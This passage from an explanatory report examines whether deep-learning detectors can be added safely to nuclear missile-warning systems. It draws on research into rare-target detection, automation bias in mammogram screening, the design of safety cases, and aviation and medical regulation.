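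Human operators also miss targets, and they miss a larger share when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

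In the year of missile tracks described earlier, 64 of the 15,651 alarms that reached the operators were real, or 0.4 per cent. If the operators dismissed 30 per cent of the real alarms, they would miss 19 launches a year. Warning crews probably do much better, since they follow procedures and can consult other sensors. But training alone may not prevent such misses. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

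Research has found that people can still tell rare targets from other things about as well as common ones, but demand more evidence before reporting them. This higher threshold is sensible for someone who wants to make as few errors as possible, because nearly all the pictures contain no target, but it is a bad policy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, and a warning crew gets much the same feedback when one alarm after another turns out to be false. The pooled figure may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Few of the experiments used base rates below 1 per cent, the range that applies to missile warning.

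Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 volunteers look for a T among Ls and asked them at intervals whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If that also holds for warning crews, shorter shifts might help more than telling people to be suspicious. But the study's rare targets appeared in 10 per cent of the pictures, and the volunteers were at home on their own computers.

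Remedies for missed rare targets have a poor record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting test cases among mammograms did no better than having two people screen each one. Feeding a recorded launch into the live system every day tests the equipment well, but it may do little for the crew's vigilance.

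### What people miss when a detector helps them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can make an operator's errors depend on the detector's, which a safeguard should avoid.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, measured this with about 150 students who looked for cancers pasted into mammograms. Each student saw 300 images, 30 of them with a cancer. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. When the aid failed to flag a cancer, the students became more likely to miss it. Earlier studies had found the same effect with aids that mark a spot on the image. The students missed fewer cancers when the aid gave a definite message and appeared only for suspected cancers, without also labelling images as clear. For missile warning, this suggests that software should show no message for tracks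 it classifies as harmless. However, the students were not radiologists, and no one's health depended on their answers.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists examined 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

| | Cancers flagged (of 379) | Healthy women flagged (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 241 | 17 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 318 | 126 |
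| Study radiologists with AI | 295 | 57 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 |

With the AI's help, the radiologists flagged less than half as many healthy women but missed 23 more cancers than they did alone. They had become better at telling healthy women from women with cancer. On the bell-curve model used earlier, the distance between the groups grew from 1.4 to 1.8 standard deviations. But the radiologists had also raised their threshold for flagging a woman, so adding the AI as a safeguard against missed cancers would have increased the number missed.

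The table also shows how much a test can overstate human readers' performance. On the same mammograms, radiologists flagged 64 per cent of the cancers in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and 84 per cent in the study, where half the cases had cancer. Part of the gap may come from differences between the readers and procedures, but a military exercise full of simulated attacks could overstate a crew's performance in the same way.

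People and AI make somewhat different mistakes, which is the best argument for combining them. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 breast cancers that an AI had missed with 11 that human readers had missed. The cancers missed by the AI had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those missed by the human readers. The study left out cancers that both had missed, so it cannot show how correlated the errors are. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening* reports a comparison for lung nodules that did include shared misses. Radiologists missed 91 nodules that an AI found, the AI missed 68 that radiologists found, and in 89 patients neither found the nodule. If each of those 89 patients is counted as having one nodule, the AI caught about half of the nodules that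 the radiologists missed.

Operators can judge more independently of a detector if they examine the image before seeing its output. Patterson and Kunar describe this as standard practice with older detection aids, where a radiologist examines the image alone, then looks again with the aid on. In laboratory studies, this led to better detection than showing the aid's marks from the start, but a missile crew might not have time to look twice.

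### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When a detector's miss rate is unknown, the people making the argument can sometimes choose a use for which they don't need it. For a network in a missile-warning centre, whether they can do this depends largely on what happens to a launch that the network scores too low.

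| Role of the network | Effect of a missed launch | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Adds alarms to those of the old system | The old system can still report it | Few extra false alarms, and a crew as attentive as before |
| Puts the most suspicious tracks first | The crew sees it later | That the delay is short enough |
| Removes tracks from the screen | The crew never sees it | A low miss rate on real launches |

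In the top row, the combined system can't miss more launches than the old one did, however poor the network is and however correlated their errors are. Developers can measure the extra false alarms on ordinary tracks, which are plentiful. But if the crew start to feel reassured when the network raises no alarm, they may dismiss alarms from the old system that they would once have taken seriously, and so miss launches that it detected.

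Restricting a detector to easy cases does not by itself make it safe. Several studies of breast screening have considered letting an AI clear the least suspicious mammograms so that radiologists can concentrate on the rest. In one, covered by *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, this would have spared radiologists 53 per cent of 9,581 examinations, but the cleared examinations included seven of the 68 cancers. The exact confidence interval for that miss rate is 4 to 20 per cent. This task belongs in the bottom row of the table because nobody would look at the cleared images again.

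Developers can also run a detector alongside the old system and record its output without showing it to the crew. This avoids automation bias and puts nobody at risk. A missile centre would have a good estimate of the network's false alarm rate within weeks, though the trial should last at least a year to include every season's sunlight. Evidence about misses accumulates much more slowly, because there are about 65 launches a year, and the record won't include launches that both systems miss.

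*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* describes a similar case, in which researchers on a Swedish lung-screening project ran an AI on all 990 of their scans. The AI missed or underrated 29 scans that people had classed as positive or intermediate, a false-negative rate of 14 per cent, but it missed none of the cancers that doctors treated during the study. The researchers then reclassified the 29 scans by newer criteria and considered all of them negative. The newer criteria may well be right, but re-checking only the disagreements favours the AI, as described earlier. In a fair trial, researchers would fix the criteria in advance or apply new ones to every scan.

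A safety case should also state when operators will switch the detector off. Suppose it sets a maximum miss rate of 1 per cent and requires operators to switch the detector off if it misses three launches in a year. With 65 launches a year, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of being switched off in any year, while one with a miss rate of 5 per cent has a 64 per cent chance. The rule works only while the old system keeps running, because otherwise nobody would know about the misses. Operators can add conditions that don't depend on misses, such as a jump in false alarms, a new sensor or an unexplained change in the scores of recorded launches.

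Safety cases can become a formality. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found a widespread assumption among those involved in its safety case that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. No nuclear attack has occurred in the decades that missile-warning systems have operated, so their record of never missing one doesn't show that they would detect one. That record could still lead people to assume the systems are reliable, as happened with the Nimrod.

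### How aviation and medicine handle the missing number

Airliner makers have to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, usually taken to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. For software, though, regulators accept a standard called DO-178C, which prescribes how engineers must work rather than a maximum failure rate, because its drafters knew of no method that could estimate a failure rate with enough confidence. For the most critical programs, engineers have to trace the code to written requirements and test every condition in every decision.

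A deep network does not fit this scheme because no requirement corresponds to a particular parameter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed separate guidance for machine learning. Its 2024 version covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems that act without human oversight. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications.

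American rules for medical devices rely more on measurement. Makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans have to show that doctors perform better with it than without it, so the test covers the person and the detector together. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers get advance approval for a plan that sets out which changes they may make later, such as retraining the network on new data, and which tests the new version must pass. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

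Missile warning cannot fully adopt either approach, because it has no archive of attacks on which to compare crews with and without the software, and nobody can show that training data represent an attack that has never happened. Its operators could still adopt parts of both approaches by defining the conditions in which a network may be used, testing it together with the crew on ordinary launches and false tracks, and setting the tests for a retrained version before anyone builds it. A person's presence alone would not make a human check sufficient in either field.

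### The dispute over AI in early warning

Anand and colleagues expect that deep learning could reduce both false alarms and misses and give leaders more time. Agahi adds that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. The reduction in false alarms is the best supported of these possible benefits, because developers can test for it on thousands of real tracks.

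The argument about time is less certain. Satellites already detect a launch within seconds, so AI could save time mainly in interpreting the data. Leaders could use that time to call the other side, which is why Messmer thinks AI in early warning could reduce the risk of escalation. But Anand and colleagues list pre-emption among the things more time would allow. SIPRI warns in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that faster systems could instead put armed forces under pressure to react faster.

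Many who see benefits in AI want it to inform decisions without ever making them. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's President Xi and US President Biden agreed on this in November 2024. Such pledges rule out letting a machine launch missiles, but people could still follow a machine's advice too readily. Messmer points out that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved.

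SIPRI adds that an opaque recommendation can bias a leader towards acting, and that operators may lose skills they no longer practise. People can also trust a system too little and ignore correct information from it, as SIPRI noted in its 2024 paper. The mammogram studies support the worry that advice changes what people overlook, but they can't show how strong the effect would be in a command centre.

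People working without AI are also an imperfect standard for comparison. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting retaliation shot down a Ukrainian airliner. A program that compared the radar track with civil flight plans might have prevented this. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's expectations about how a war would start helped him dismiss a false missile warning.

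The case for keeping deep learning out of nuclear warning rests on the lack of data and tests. Messmer argues that AI cannot handle a nuclear crisis because such crises are rare, depend on context and have left little training data. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, notes that there are extensive records of older ballistic missiles but that newer ones may require simulated data. Some experts expect states to keep using rule-based programs for these reasons, and researchers at Russia's defence ministry consider the opacity and fragility of current AI a major obstacle to its use in the country's missile forces, according to SIPRI.

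These objections are strong against a network that declares or rules out a nuclear attack. They are weaker against one that only marks doubtful tracks, because real data exist for that task and the old alarms remain in place. They also apply in part to the present systems, since nobody has tested a rule-based program on a real attack either, and the false alarms of 1960 and 1983 occurred without deep learning. However, a rule-based program has the advantage that engineers can work out how it would respond to an input that has never occurred.

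Rautenbach would rather change launch policy so that leaders have more time to discover that an alarm is false. A country could stop planning to launch its missiles before an attack arrives, or keep them in a state that takes longer to launch. This would help whether the error came from a network, a rule or a person, and would not require anyone to know the detector's error rates. The usual objection is that missiles in silos might not survive a real attack. That matters less to a country with submarines at sea, because the submarines' missiles would still be available afterwards.

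In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to hold independent, periodic reviews of how its systems could fail by accident, and for those reviews to cover AI. It argues that human control means little if leaders depend on assessments they cannot check, and that AI is entering intelligence analysis and decision support as well as command systems. It also warns that earlier reviews may have assumed that technology can be adequately tested and validated, an assumption that may no longer hold. Reviewers with access to secret records could answer questions that outsiders cannot, such as whether Northrop Grumman's filter removes the tracks it classifies as false from the operator's screen or only marks them.
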